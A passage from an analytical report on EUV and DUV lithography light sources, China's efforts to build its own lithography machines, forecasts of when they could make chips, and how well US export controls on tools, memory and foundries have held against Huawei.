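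Specifications for the NXE:3400C, a production machine from 2019, give an idea of the combined effect. ASML rates it at 170 wafers an hour for a dose of 20 mJ/cm² and 135 for 30 mJ/cm². The extra 10 mJ/cm² adds 5.5 seconds per wafer, so exposure at 30 mJ/cm² takes roughly 16 seconds and everything else about 10. If the source delivers 250 W, exposure takes almost four times as long as in the ideal case, and only about 0.5% of the light is used to expose the wafer. Laser Focus World's *Multilayer mirrors enable next-generation EUV lithography* likewise puts the share that passes through all the optics below 1%. With the same losses, a 15 W source would take about four and a half minutes to expose each wafer.

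*ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that the most powerful source in ASML's current machines delivers 600 W. ASML reached its record of 1,000 W in April 2025, according to its *Our business strategy*. The record source used 100,000 droplets a second, up from 60,000 in the latest commercial models, and fired three laser pulses at each droplet, two to shape it and one to heat it. Heise's *EUV Lithography* reports that ASML expects the technology to be ready for mass production by 2030, in machines that process 330 wafers an hour.

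More power also means more heat. ASML engineer van de Kerkhof (2023) warns that the mask, wafer and mirrors absorb much of the added light, and that pellicles must also withstand it.

Announced power figures for EUV sources are not always comparable. In 2019 ASML announced 500 W, but the source reached that power only in 15-millisecond bursts and was on 3% of the time, so its average power was about 15 W. The 1,000 W result is more convincing because ASML says that source met all the requirements a customer would set.

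### Other ways to make the light

Chinese groups are studying three alternatives to ASML's CO₂ laser. The one closest to ASML's design still heats tin, but with a solid-state laser, which amplifies light in a crystal instead of a gas. Solid-state lasers are more compact than CO₂ lasers, and those with a wavelength of 2 micrometres turn 10–15% of their electricity into light.

The main obstacle is the density of the plasma. A laser can heat plasma only up to a certain density, which is inversely proportional to the square of the laser's wavelength. That limit is about 100 times as high for a 1-micrometre laser as for a CO₂ laser, whose wavelength is 10.6 micrometres. Hu, He and colleagues (2025) explain in *Experimental Study on EUV Radiation Characteristics* that the resulting plasma is denser and more opaque, so it traps more of its own EUV light.

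Researchers have found ways to reduce this loss. Polek, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Extreme Ultraviolet Emission from Laser-heated Blow-Off Tin Plasmas*, used a weak pulse to blow tin off a thin foil, let it spread for a few hundred nanoseconds and heated it with a second pulse. This produced up to 35% more EUV light per unit of laser energy than hitting the foil directly. In *40% boost in extreme ultraviolet conversion efficiency*, splitting a 2-micrometre laser pulse into two beams raised conversion efficiency from 2.6% to 3.6%. Sugiura, Yazawa and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient extreme ultraviolet emission by multiple laser pulses*, reached 4.7% with 1-micrometre lasers.

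A CO₂ laser still converts more of its light to EUV, at 6–7%, but it wastes much more electricity. Multiplying each laser's electrical efficiency by its conversion efficiency gives about 0.2% for CO₂ and 0.4–0.5% for the 2-micrometre solid-state laser. In theory, the solid-state laser already needs less than half the electricity for the same amount of EUV light.

Scaling up the two-beam experiment is much harder. It used 40 millijoules per shot, but to match ASML's 250 W source at 3.6% efficiency, the laser would need to deliver about 720 millijoules 50,000 times a second.

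A discharge-produced plasma source uses a large electric current instead of a powerful laser. The current passes through tin vapour between two electrodes, and its magnetic field squeezes the vapour until it is hot enough to emit EUV light. The equipment is simpler and cheaper, but the electrodes sit right beside the plasma, where they wear away, shed debris and become hard to cool. These problems get worse as the power rises, so discharge sources suit inspection and research better than mass production. ASML says it looked at the alternatives about 25 years ago and chose laser-produced plasma, expecting less downtime and more room to increase power.

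Accelerators can produce EUV light without tin. They send electrons at nearly the speed of light through a row of magnets that make them swerve from side to side and emit light. If the electrons travel in clumps shorter than the light's wavelength, the light waves they emit add up, and the power rises with the square of the number of electrons in each clump. One accelerator could in principle supply several lithography machines with clean, powerful light. xLight, an American company, advertises sources of up to 3,000 W.

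*Weak-Strong Steady-State Microbunching Accelerator Light Source* (2026) describes a design that circulates electrons in a ring and reuses them on every lap. It should produce 1,000 W of EUV light, but the lasers that gather the electrons into clumps need about 1 megawatt of light stored between mirrors, which is close to the limit of current technology. An accelerator is also large and expensive, and if it fails, every machine connected to it stops.

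ASML is keeping its tin-and-laser light source, according to *ASML snubs Elon Musk-backed particle accelerator chipmaking tech* (Shilov, 2026). Van Gerven points out that if power no longer limits ASML's machines, its rivals will have to compete on efficiency, reliability or cost. But a Chinese developer that can't buy ASML's machines could find even an expensive source worth building.

### ASML's path from prototype to commercial chips

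ASML told Reuters that it built its first working EUV prototype in 2001 and that the first commercial chips followed in 2019. The last column below uses the simple calculation above, with the same mirrors and dose throughout.

| Year | Milestone | Source power | Ideal exposure time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | First working prototype | – | – |
| 2006 | Two test machines go to research centres in Belgium and the United States; ASML chooses CO₂ lasers and tin | – | – |
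| 2010 | First pre-production machine, the NXE:3100 | 1 W | 18 minutes |
| 2013 | NXE:3300B, the first with a numerical aperture of 0.33 | 80 W after improvements | 13 seconds |
| 2018 | Chipmakers accept the NXE:3400B for production, at 125 wafers an hour | 250 W | 4.3 seconds |
| 2019 | Phones with EUV-made chips go on sale | 250 W | 4.3 seconds |
| 2022 | Prototype of a stronger source | 500 W | 2.1 seconds |
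| 2025 | Demonstration of the latest source | 1,000 W | 1.1 seconds |

An American research machine, the Engineering Test Stand, was already printing 100 nm features in 2001 (Tichenor, 2002). ASML had planned to bring EUV into production around 2010, but it took almost a decade longer. According to van Gerven (2025), in *ASML's road to 1000-watt EUV source power*, the weak light source was by far the main reason for the delay.

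ASML's newer high-aperture machines also show how long it takes to make a working machine reliable. In September 2026, nearly three years after ASML shipped the first one, customers had ten in operation, and all of ASML's high-aperture machines had exposed more than 1.35 million wafers. The machines were available 84% of the time, according to IT之家's *ASML：High NA EUV累计曝光超135万片晶圆，10台客户系统投运* (2026). ASML hoped to reach 90% by the end of 2026.

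A new manufacturer needn't take 18 years, because ASML and its partners have already shown that tin works, that flattening the droplets helps and that hydrogen can keep the collector clean. But ASML buys about 80% of what goes into its products from suppliers, including mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both German companies. A Chinese manufacturer cut off from these suppliers has to develop many of the parts as well as the machine itself.

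## China's own lithography machines and what they have shown

China has built at least one EUV machine that produces light, and in 2026 it began making immersion DUV machines in small numbers. Neither type is publicly known to have made an advanced chip for sale, and SMIC still relies on imported machines.

News coverage of Chinese lithography often fails to distinguish three milestones, and forecasts for China disagree partly because they refer to different ones. A machine reaches first light when its source works and the EUV beam gets through the optics. It makes a first working chip when it can print one layer on top of another accurately enough for the circuit to function. Volume production means thousands of wafers a month with acceptable yield and uptime. ASML took 18 years to get from a working prototype to commercial chips.

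### The prototype in Shenzhen

According to Reuters, a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen finished an EUV prototype in early 2025. It fills almost an entire factory floor. The team first tried to match the size of ASML's machine. When that failed, they made theirs many times larger to get more power. When Reuters published its account in December 2025, the machine was producing EUV light and the team was testing it, but it had not made a working chip.

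The builders were former ASML engineers who reverse-engineered the company's machines. Some were recently retired, Chinese-born engineers who knew the technology and had fewer professional ties to worry about. One recruit received a generous signing bonus and an identity card in a false name. Inside the laboratory, he recognised former ASML colleagues who were also using aliases.

ASML has never sold an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, so the team had to find parts elsewhere. It salvaged some from older ASML machines and got others from ASML's suppliers through second-hand markets, sometimes using intermediary companies to hide the buyer. The prototype also contains export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon, Japan's two makers of lithography machines. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components of EUV and DUV machines, and get a bonus if they succeed. A camera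 films each desk.

Salvaged parts can be enough to build one prototype, but they are a poor basis for a production line, because each additional machine would need another set of scarce parts unless Chinese suppliers had learned to make them.

The Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, worked out how to get EUV light into the prototype's optical system. That made the machine operational, though its optics still need a lot of refinement. Reuters' sources think the prototype trails ASML's machines largely because the team can't get optics like those from Zeiss. A more powerful laser could compensate if the mirrors absorb too much light, but it wouldn't correct errors in where they direct it.

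The Chinese government runs the project, and Huawei coordinates the participating companies and state institutes, which have thousands of engineers working on it. The government wants the prototype to produce its first working chips by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

Much of this account comes from anonymous sources, and some claims have more support than others:

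| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The prototype exists, makes EUV light and has made no working chips | Two people with knowledge of the project |
| Former ASML engineers reverse-engineered ASML's machines | The same two people |
| The government's target is 2028 | The same two people |
| 2030 is more realistic | People close to the project |
| Huawei coordinates the work | The same two people and a third source |
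| The Changchun institute made the optical breakthrough | One of the two people |
| The prototype contains Nikon and Canon parts | One of the two people and another source |
| Recruits received false identity cards | Two people, independently |
| China offered foreign-based experts signing bonuses of 3–5 million yuan | Government policy documents |
| The Changchun institute offered "uncapped" salaries to lithography researchers | A notice on its website |
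| A Shanghai group filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months | Patent filings |
| Sellers auctioned older ASML equipment in China as late as October 2025 | Listings on Alibaba Auction |

The documents establish that China was recruiting lithography experts, that its researchers were working on EUV sources and that old ASML equipment was for sale there. None of them shows the prototype, and only two people's accounts support the claims that it exists and has produced light.

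Their account is still fairly credible, because someone trying to exaggerate China's progress would probably not have volunteered that the optics were crude and the official deadline unrealistic. WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reports that Yu Chengdong (also known as Richard Yu), who heads Huawei's consumer business, later confirmed that China was developing its own EUV machines. He said this in the autumn of 2026 and gave no timetable. His statement is strong evidence that the programme exists, but it doesn't show how well the prototype works.

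Public reports since December 2025 show little progress beyond first light. In July 2026, Reuters still described the prototype as years from production. In August, the headline of *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) referred to "an EUV prototype with no chips". Nobody has reported a working chip, though the project is secret and could have advanced further without outsiders knowing.

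### Langdao's light source

Chinese companies are more open about components. In October 2026, Langdao Silex, a start-up founded in 2024, showed a prototype EUV light source at an industrial fair in Shanghai. The source heats tin with a laser, as ASML's does. Staff at the stand told the newspaper Jiefang Daily that 90% of the system was domestic and that mass production was three to five years away.

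The performance figures come from Langdao's product page for the FlintNano, a low-power model. EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* lists a 1,000 W laser, more than 15 W of EUV light and over 100 hours of continuous operation. According to the article, nobody has verified that the FlintNano was the model on display, and the page doesn't state where Langdao measured the power. HardverFokusz's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026) gives a conversion efficiency above 2%.

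The measuring point matters a great deal, because a source loses most of its light on the way to the intermediate focus, where ASML measures power. Langdao's own figures suggest that it measured closer to the plasma:

light from the plasma = 1,000 W × 2% = 20 W

In ASML's 2019 source, about 19% of the EUV light from the plasma reached the intermediate focus. With the same losses, Langdao's source would deliver about 4 W there. To deliver 15 W, it would have to turn 1.5% of its laser power into EUV light at the focus. ASML's source reached 1.2%, with three times the conversion efficiency. Langdao's 2% conversion efficiency is a minimum, so its source could deliver somewhat more than 4 W, but 15 W looks unlikely.

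The last two columns below assume the same losses and dose as for ASML's NXE:3400C, with 10 seconds for handling each wafer:

| Power at the intermediate focus | Exposure time per wafer | Wafers per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 W, if Langdao measured at the plasma | 17 minutes | 4 |
| 15 W, if Langdao measured at the focus | 4.5 minutes | 13 |
| 250 W, ASML's production source in 2018 | 16 seconds | about 135 |

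Even the lower power is enough to test resists and mirrors or to expose a few wafers. TMTPost's *厚度决定速度*, a Chinese article on the company, says the prototype can be used for exposure tests but still lacks the power, stability and customer validation needed for a production source. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, also names output power and long-term stability as the main engineering problems.

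One hundred hours is just over four days. A collector mirror lasted about 23 days in ASML's 2019 source and now lasts well over a year. Running at low power is also an easier test of the mirror, because a stronger source throws far more tin at it. Langdao is developing a more powerful model, the FlintMicro, which HardverFokusz describes as past the proof-of-principle stage.

The claim of 90% domestic parts is harder to assess because it matters which tenth is foreign. A laser or a droplet generator is much harder to replace than most of the other parts. TMTPost says that most of the core components are Langdao's own or come from Chinese suppliers, including collectors from companies and institutes linked to Changchun and vacuum systems from other offshoots of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It considers this the first time anyone in China has got the laser, droplets, collector, vacuum system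 and controls working together. If that is right, the prototype is an advance in integration, whatever its power. But the claim is hard to reconcile with the Shenzhen machine, which had a working source by early 2025. Perhaps TMTPost meant the first such source made mostly from Chinese parts, or the first one shown in public.

Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* points out that a finished light source would still be only part of a lithography machine. TMTPost cites two Chinese estimates of the light source's share of a machine's value, 15% and 20%. The optics account for a larger share in both.

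### Research in Shanghai, Harbin and elsewhere

Lin Nan, who once headed light-source technology at ASML, now leads the team at the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics that filed the eight patents. The institute is also part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. PhoneArena's *China moves closer to creating crucial tool* describes the team's work as a possible step towards a Chinese EUV machine.

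In 2025 the team reported a conversion efficiency of 3.42% using a solid-state laser with a wavelength of 1 micrometre. That is a good result for such a laser and more than half the 6% of ASML's carbon dioxide laser. If a source with this efficiency lost the same share of its light as ASML's on the way to the focus, it would need about 38 kilowatts of laser power to deliver 250 W, while ASML's needed 21.5 kilowatts. A laboratory can measure efficiency with single shots, but the laser in a working source would also have to hit tens of thousands of droplets a second for weeks.

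Researchers at the Harbin Institute of Technology work on discharge sources. There seems to be no public power figure for a Harbin source, so it is impossible to say how far it falls short of 250 W.

Earlier claims about discharge sources went well beyond the evidence. In 2025, a photograph circulated of a machine said to be Huawei's EUV tool, with the Changchun institute's name on it. All About Industries' *If ASML is not allowed to deliver to China* repeated a claim that the machine used a discharge source and would begin trial production in the third quarter of 2025 and mass production in 2026. Neither appears to have happened. After the date for trial production had passed, Reuters reported that a prototype had not produced working chips.

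In *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"*, TechInsights accepts that discharge sources are simpler and cheaper for inspecting masks, but doubts that this advantage carries over to lithography. Japan's experience supports this doubt. The Japanese company Ushio developed a discharge source, then repurposed it for mask inspection around 2013, and it went into commercial inspection machines about three years later (Mizoguchi, 2025, *Today and Future of High Power EUV Source*).

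Lumiverse, another Chinese company, makes EUV light through high-harmonic generation, which converts a very short laser pulse into light of a much shorter wavelength. Its source produces 1 microwatt, according to an article reposted on SemiWiki, a forum for chip engineers. A lithography machine needs at least 200 million times as much. The company intends the source for inspection and measurement, for which a tiny, bright spot of light can be enough.

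A powerful light source is not enough to make an EUV programme succeed, as the Japanese light-source maker Gigaphoton found. According to Mizoguchi, Gigaphoton demonstrated 330 W with a laser-and-tin source, over 20 times Langdao's figure. But ASML had bought Gigaphoton's competitor Cymer in 2013, and Nikon and Canon had given up on EUV machines. Gigaphoton had nobody to sell to and closed its development site in 2022. Langdao, by contrast, should have no difficulty finding a customer in China if its source becomes good enough.

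### Why Chinese announcements need care

*Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, argues that local governments, universities and companies in China have good reason to overstate their progress, since good news brings recognition and money from Beijing. Its main example is Xizhi, a machine announced by the Hangzhou city government. Xizhi writes circuits with a beam of electrons, and officials claimed it could write lines 8 nm wide, which would match the rated resolution of ASML's high-aperture EUV machines. The claim may well be true, but the beam has to draw the pattern bit by bit, so the machine is far too slow for mass production.

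*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) cites two South Korean experts who make a similar case about Langdao. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University suspects that China publicises prototypes partly to persuade Washington that the export controls are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University points to the pressure on state-backed projects to produce results. Ahn adds that China announced a DUV machine a few years ago and that he has yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production.

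This doesn't apply to the Shenzhen prototype in the same way, because China kept it secret. If the government had wanted to use the machine as leverage in negotiations, it probably would have revealed it.

### Three names behind the immersion DUV machines

China is much closer to making its own immersion DUV machines, the kind SMIC already uses for 7 nm chips. The reports describe overlapping work by three companies.

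Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) is China's oldest maker of lithography machines. Nikkei Asia's 2025 feature *Can China build its own ASML?* dates the company to 2002 and says its machines could make 90 nm chips. An executive at another equipment maker told Nikkei Asia of a customer whose SMEE machine still didn't work properly after a year in the factory. SMEE is strongest in i-line machines, an older and simpler type, but CSIS puts its share of the world market for them at only 4%.

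Yuliangsheng is a start-up affiliated with SiCarrier, a toolmaker that received support from Huawei, according to Nikkei Asia. Huawei denies any affiliation with SiCarrier. TrendForce's *SMIC Said to Test Chinese-Made DUV Lithography Tool from SiCarrier Affiliate* (2025) relayed a September 2025 Financial Times report that SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's first machine.

The third company, Shanghai Aishengna, came to public attention in July 2026. The Information reported that an unnamed state-backed company had started manufacturing immersion DUV machines, and Reuters identified it two days later. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), which carries the Reuters story, attributes the identification to a single person, who said Aishengna had taken in teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng. Corporate records support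 part of this. They show that Aishengna dates from August 2023, has two state-owned shareholders and 7 billion yuan of registered capital, and shares an address with Yuliangsheng.

| Reported | Outlet | Company | Production or testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Financial Times | Yuliangsheng | SMIC testing one machine |
| 2026 | SMEE, at a trade fair | SMEE | 28 nm immersion machine in final customer validation |
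| July 2026 | The Information and Reuters | Aishengna | About five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027 |
| September 2026 | Financial Times | Yuliangsheng | 12 machines by the end of 2026 |

If Aishengna has absorbed Yuliangsheng's team, the plans for five and 12 machines may describe the same programme, and adding them could count the same machines twice. The higher figure could reflect a faster schedule or include prototypes. Both plans come from anonymous sources, and no company has published a count of machines delivered.

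The Information named the first customers as SMIC and Hua Hong, China's two largest foundries, and CXMT, its largest memory maker. The machines would therefore get a wide range of tests. Reuters' source expected them to need further testing and said they were far from matching ASML's.

### Results from the factories so far

TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026) summarises the most recent account of the tests, by the Financial Times. SMIC and Huawei were both running Yuliangsheng's machine on their production lines, but on simpler chips than the AI processors China ultimately wants it to make. Foundries had bought Chinese machines but still relied on ASML's for production.

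Starting with simple chips makes sense because a foundry can print most layers of a 28 nm chip in a single exposure, so small alignment errors do little harm. At 7 nm, multipatterning needs several exposures to line up within a few nanometres. A machine can therefore pass its tests at 28 nm and still be unsuitable for making Ascend dies. Nobody has published alignment, throughput or yield figures for the Chinese machines at any node.

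Some of Yuliangsheng's prototypes also depend on foreign parts, especially lenses and light sources. The Financial Times reported that the company uses Zeiss projection lenses. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, and the newspaper's sources suggested that the lenses could have come from China's second-hand market. If so, Yuliangsheng may have to find an old machine for each new one it builds, which would make it very difficult to build 20 a year.

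Huawei is trying to fix the weaknesses in both lenses and light sources. Its investment arm, Habo, has invested in Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, which makes lenses, and RSLaser, which makes DUV light sources. SMEE's 28 nm machine reportedly already uses an RSLaser source, so China may be able to supply its own light sources before its own lenses.

Huawei contributes more than money. Lin Qingyuan of the research firm Bernstein says it plays "a project management role" in the DUV effort (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*). It can press suppliers to work together and persuade factories to try an unproven machine. Reuters' sources described Huawei as having much the same role in the EUV project. The journal American Affairs reports that other companies depend on Huawei's leadership but are wary of its growing power.

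Chinese chipmakers have been willing to put up with poor domestic tools. Nikkei Asia reported that SMIC and CXMT both continued trials of Chinese equipment despite losing significant yield. They also share data from their foreign machines to help Chinese toolmakers tune the domestic ones. A new lithography company elsewhere would struggle to find such patient customers, and this support is one of the better reasons to expect the DUV machines to improve.

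### Whether five machines are few

The American forecasting group AI Futures Project predicted in June 2026 that Chinese lithography would reach commercial-scale production in the mid-2030s. News of mass production a month later doesn't refute that forecast. James notes that China plans to make five machines a year, while ASML makes 130. JP Morgan analysts also warned that making a handful of immersion machines is very different from making ones that a factory can rely on for thousands of wafer runs.

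The argument about the number of machines is the weaker of the two. ASML's NXT:2050i can process 295 wafers an hour. If it runs 80% of the time, it makes about 170,000 exposures a month. A 7 nm wafer needs up to 34 patterning steps without EUV, so one machine could in theory do all the patterning for about 5,000 wafers a month. Five machines could handle 25,000, more than Nikkei's estimate of China's entire output of 7 nm and 5 nm-class wafers. Twenty would be enough for the country's target of 100,000 wafers. Factories never quite reach a machine's rated speed, but even at half that speed, twenty machines could handle 50,000 wafers a month.

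How much the Chinese machines matter therefore depends on their quality. Twenty machines as good as ASML's would be enough to supply China's advanced foundries at commercial scale, but not its whole chip industry. If SMIC were using the machines planned for 2027 to make 7 nm chips in volume by the end of the decade, a mid-2030s forecast for immersion DUV would have been too late. As of December 2026, the machines have not passed any public test that would justify moving the forecast.

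They are even weaker evidence about EUV. Like a DUV machine, an EUV machine needs fast, precise stages for the wafer and mask, so some experience would carry over. But its light source, mirrors, masks and vacuum system have no close counterpart in a DUV machine.

### When a Chinese EUV machine could make chips

Most of the published forecasts are for different things:

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What it refers to | Expected |
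|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese government, according to Reuters' sources | December 2025 | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project | December 2025 | Working chips from the prototype | 2030 |
| Langdao's staff | October 2026 | Mass production of its light source | 2029–2031 |
| Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive | April 2025 | Development of EUV technology | "Many, many years" |
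| Epoch AI | 2026 | Chinese EUV | After 2030 |
| AI Futures Project | June 2026 | Commercial-scale production | Mid-2030s |
| Experts cited by Jo | October 2026 | A viable EUV machine | Probably not before 2036 |

Many of these timelines are compatible. The prototype could make a working chip in 2030, Langdao could be selling light sources by 2031, and China could still have no machine fit for volume production until 2036 or later. The government's target does conflict with the insiders' estimate, and the insiders are more believable because they know the project and have no obvious reason to make it look slower than it is.

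The case for an early date is that China is copying a machine that already works. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst who used to work at ASML, told Reuters that a Chinese EUV machine was technically feasible and only a matter of time because China doesn't have to start from zero. The former ASML engineers in Shenzhen also know many details of ASML's machines.

China also has plenty of money. ASML spent more than €6 billion on EUV research and development over 17 years. Nikkei Asia reports that the latest phase of China's national chip fund has 344 billion yuan, about $48 billion, and focuses on the lithography supply chain.

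Fouquet told Nikkei Asia that nobody can reproduce an EUV machine in a few years because the knowledge is spread over too many people. Most of the specialists who develop ASML's light source, he said, have no idea how the optics work. ASML has a commercial interest in seeming hard to copy, but his argument fits what Reuters found in Shenzhen, where the optics still held up a team with expert knowledge of the machine. Zeiss told Nikkei Asia that the optics for ASML's latest machines took 25 years of joint development and more than 10 million working hours, and hiring a few dozen engineers can't replace all of that work.

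The bank UBS has compared China's position in EUV with ASML's in 2004. ASML's machines made their first commercial chips 15 years later, so at the same pace from 2025, China's would do so in 2040. ASML's history is a useful guide, but China will probably be faster because it can avoid some of the choices and mistakes that slowed ASML.

The later years of development are harder to skip. Even with help from Zeiss, Trumpf and its largest customers, ASML needed eight years to get from its first pre-production machine to one that chipmakers accepted for production, and five years from its first machine with today's standard aperture. If the Shenzhen prototype makes a working chip in 2030 and the remaining development takes five to eight years, volume production would begin between 2035 and 2038. That agrees fairly well with the AI Futures Project and the Korean experts. The experts' doubts come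 from the weakness of Langdao's source and China's record of announcing machines that never reach production.

Epoch AI's "after 2030" is compatible with any of these dates. It also fits Epoch AI's expectation that Huawei's Ascend 970, in late 2028, would still use N+4, a process SMIC can run without EUV.

Didier Scemama, an analyst at Bank of America, gave Nikkei Asia a much wider range of five, 10 or 15 years for Chinese progress in DUV and EUV. He thought it highly unlikely that the result would compete with ASML's machines, but expected it to be "good enough for China". That lower standard is the best reason to think the 2035 estimate could be too late. A Chinese foundry without access to anything better might buy a machine that handled 13 wafers an hour, the rate for a source that delivers 15 W to the intermediate focus, though TSMC never would.

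China would need many such machines, though. If each ran half the time and a 7 nm wafer needed nine EUV exposures, the number Tom's Hardware gives, one machine could handle about 520 wafers a month, and 20,000 wafers a month would take nearly 40 machines. At the $250 million that ASML charges for one of its own, they would cost about $10 billion. Beijing could afford that, but building the machines would be harder. Each would need a full set of precision mirrors, and the only Chinese EUV machine known so far takes up most of a factory floor.

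## How far the controls on tools, memory and foundries have held

SMIC has no EUV machines, Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC has stopped making dies for the Ascend. American policy is at least partly responsible for all three. To judge how effective a control is, though, one has to compare China's actual output with what it would have been otherwise:

effect of a control = output without the control − actual output

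Nobody can observe how much Huawei would have produced without the controls. Its output in 2026 is less than 4% of Nvidia's, but that doesn't measure the effect of the controls, because Nvidia also outproduces American competitors that face no such limits. Epoch AI concludes that the controls have greatly slowed Huawei down and raised its costs. That is probably right, but no number supports it, because Epoch AI's model doesn't include a case without controls.

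### What Huawei might have made without them

An Ascend needs both logic dies and memory, so the effect of lifting the controls on one depends on how scarce the other is. A rough calculation for 2026 illustrates this. It assumes that Huawei can get 10,000 SMIC wafers a month, half of Nikkei's upper figure for all of China. At the yield assumed earlier, each wafer gives enough dies for 25 Ascend 950s. The calculation also assumes that EUV machines, or orders placed with TSMC, would double the computing power of each 950, since TSMC's N3P process is about twice as dense as SMIC's N+3. Every case includes the 430,000 910Cs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to build from old stock.

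| Case for 2026 | Ascend 950s | Total H100e | Share of Nvidia's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| All controls in place (Epoch AI's estimate) | 1.07 million | 0.9 million | 4% |
| Free access to foreign HBM | 3.0 million | 1.9 million | 8% |
| Free access to EUV or TSMC, but not to HBM | 1.07 million | 1.4 million | 6% |
| Free access to both | 3.0 million | 3.4 million | 15% |

Access to HBM alone would add about 1.0 million H100e, and access to EUV or TSMC alone about 0.5 million. Both together would add 2.5 million, more than the sum of the separate gains, because Huawei could then make more chips and better ones. The shortfall therefore cannot be divided neatly between the controls.

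The figure in the last row is probably too low. TSMC could supply more wafers than SMIC does, and Huawei would have had six years to grow if it had kept TSMC as its foundry since 2020. But memory was scarce worldwide in 2026, so Huawei might not have found enough HBM even if it could have bought it legally.

The tool and foundry controls share a row because Huawei could get dense logic dies either by making them in China with EUV machines or by ordering EUV-made dies from Taiwan. Each control therefore achieves much less if the other fails.

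Demand makes the comparison harder still. Without limits on Nvidia's sales to China, many of Huawei's customers would have bought Nvidia chips instead. Huawei might then have made fewer Ascends, but China as a whole might have had more computing power.

SemiAnalysis's shipment estimates for 2025 imply that the memory shortage reduced Huawei's shipments by 370,000 chips, or 31% of what it could have shipped. This is close to a counterfactual for memory, but not for tools or foundries. Many of the dies waiting for memory had come from TSMC through Sophgo, so if the foundry control had held, Huawei would have had fewer dies to finish and the memory shortage would have reduced its shipments by less.

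### The three controls compared

| | Tools | Memory | Foundries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meant to stop | Chinese production of logic chips at 16/14 nm and denser | Foreign HBM going into Chinese AI chips | Chinese companies ordering advanced AI dies abroad |
| What got through | Hundreds of DUV machines; most tools for stacking logic | 13 million stacks bought before the rules; some smuggled since | About 2.9 million dies |
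| Main cost to Huawei | Half the transistor density of TSMC's N3P | Fewer chips, and slower memory in many of them | Low yields at SMIC, and smaller dies |
| When a domestic substitute could remove the effect | DUV: perhaps by 2030. EUV: probably mid to late 2030s | Partly by 2028 | Already at 7 nm; for denser chips, not before EUV |

The tool controls have failed by the standard BIS set in 2022, because SMIC makes 7 nm-class chips in volume. But the controls on EUV tools have held, which is why SMIC's best process is only about as dense as TSMC's N6.

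SMIC could get this far because ASML kept selling DUV machines to China. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kína több száz ASML-rendszert vásárolt az elmúlt években* (2026) summarises a study by the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, which found that China had bought hundreds of ASML systems in recent years, including up to 90 DUV machines in a year. That estimate is plausible, because 90 would be about a third of the 279 DUV machines that ASML sold in 2025, according to ABC News, and China provided 33% of ASML's revenue that year.

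Many of those machines make older kinds of chip, and some are probably dry models, which can't print such fine layers. But SMIC doesn't need many immersion machines for its advanced lines. By the earlier calculation, 20 of them running at half their rated speed could pattern 50,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, more than twice Nikkei's figure for all of China. So a shortage of DUV machines is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese output is low.

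Other tools are easier to replace than lithography machines. James reports that Chinese toolmakers now outsell the American company KLA in etching and deposition, the steps that multipatterning uses most. KLA is a weak benchmark, however, because it mainly sells inspection equipment. A comparison with Lam Research or Tokyo Electron, which specialise in etching and deposition, would be more useful.

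The controls also largely omit the equipment for hybrid bonding, which Huawei needs for its plan to stack logic dies. Epoch AI lists the bonding and alignment machines as uncontrolled. The rules restrict Lam Research's tools for etching the vertical holes between layers, but not those of its Japanese competitor Tokyo Electron. Besi, a leading maker of machines that bond dies to wafers, made about 27% of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the fourth quarter. Some of those machines may be for memory or other chips, but Chinese demand for bonding equipment is growing while the equipment remains legal to buy.

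BIS imposed the memory control late and gave companies ample time to ship before it took effect. Samsung rushed enough memory stacks to China before the deadline for 560,000 910Cs, allowing for the losses Epoch AI assumes. That is more than half of the total Huawei is likely to have made by the end of 2026. If the rule had taken effect on the day BIS announced it, Huawei might have run short of memory a year earlier.

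Since then the control has held better. Smuggling continues, but it would have to grow enormously to change Huawei's position. In one Epoch AI scenario, Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese makers. The smuggled memory would cost over $40 billion even at a low price of $15 per gigabyte, and Huawei's output would still be only 11% of Nvidia's.

The foundry control had little effect on Huawei while it still had TSMC dies. The effect shows in the Ascend 950, which relies on SMIC and has only about two-thirds of the older 910C's computing power.

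Whether the foundry control holds in future depends largely on enforcement. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that a House member called on the government to make chipmakers check their customers properly. The rule is strict as written, but almost two years after the Sophgo orders came to light, TSMC had received no publicly known penalty for them, so other foundries have had little reason to fear one.

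### Why the limit moves from memory towards lithography

Epoch AI treats Nvidia's lead over Huawei as the product of two factors: how much usable HBM each company has, and how much computing power it pairs with each gigabyte. These figures assume that Huawei uses only Chinese HBM, so the 2026 gap is much larger than it would be for Huawei's whole output.

| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
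| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | Nearly 200 times | About 100 times |
| Memory's share of the gap, on a logarithmic scale | 81% | 52% |

The last row uses logarithms because the factors multiply. For 2026, ln 73 / ln(73 × 2.7) is 81%. By 2028, the two factors contribute about equally.

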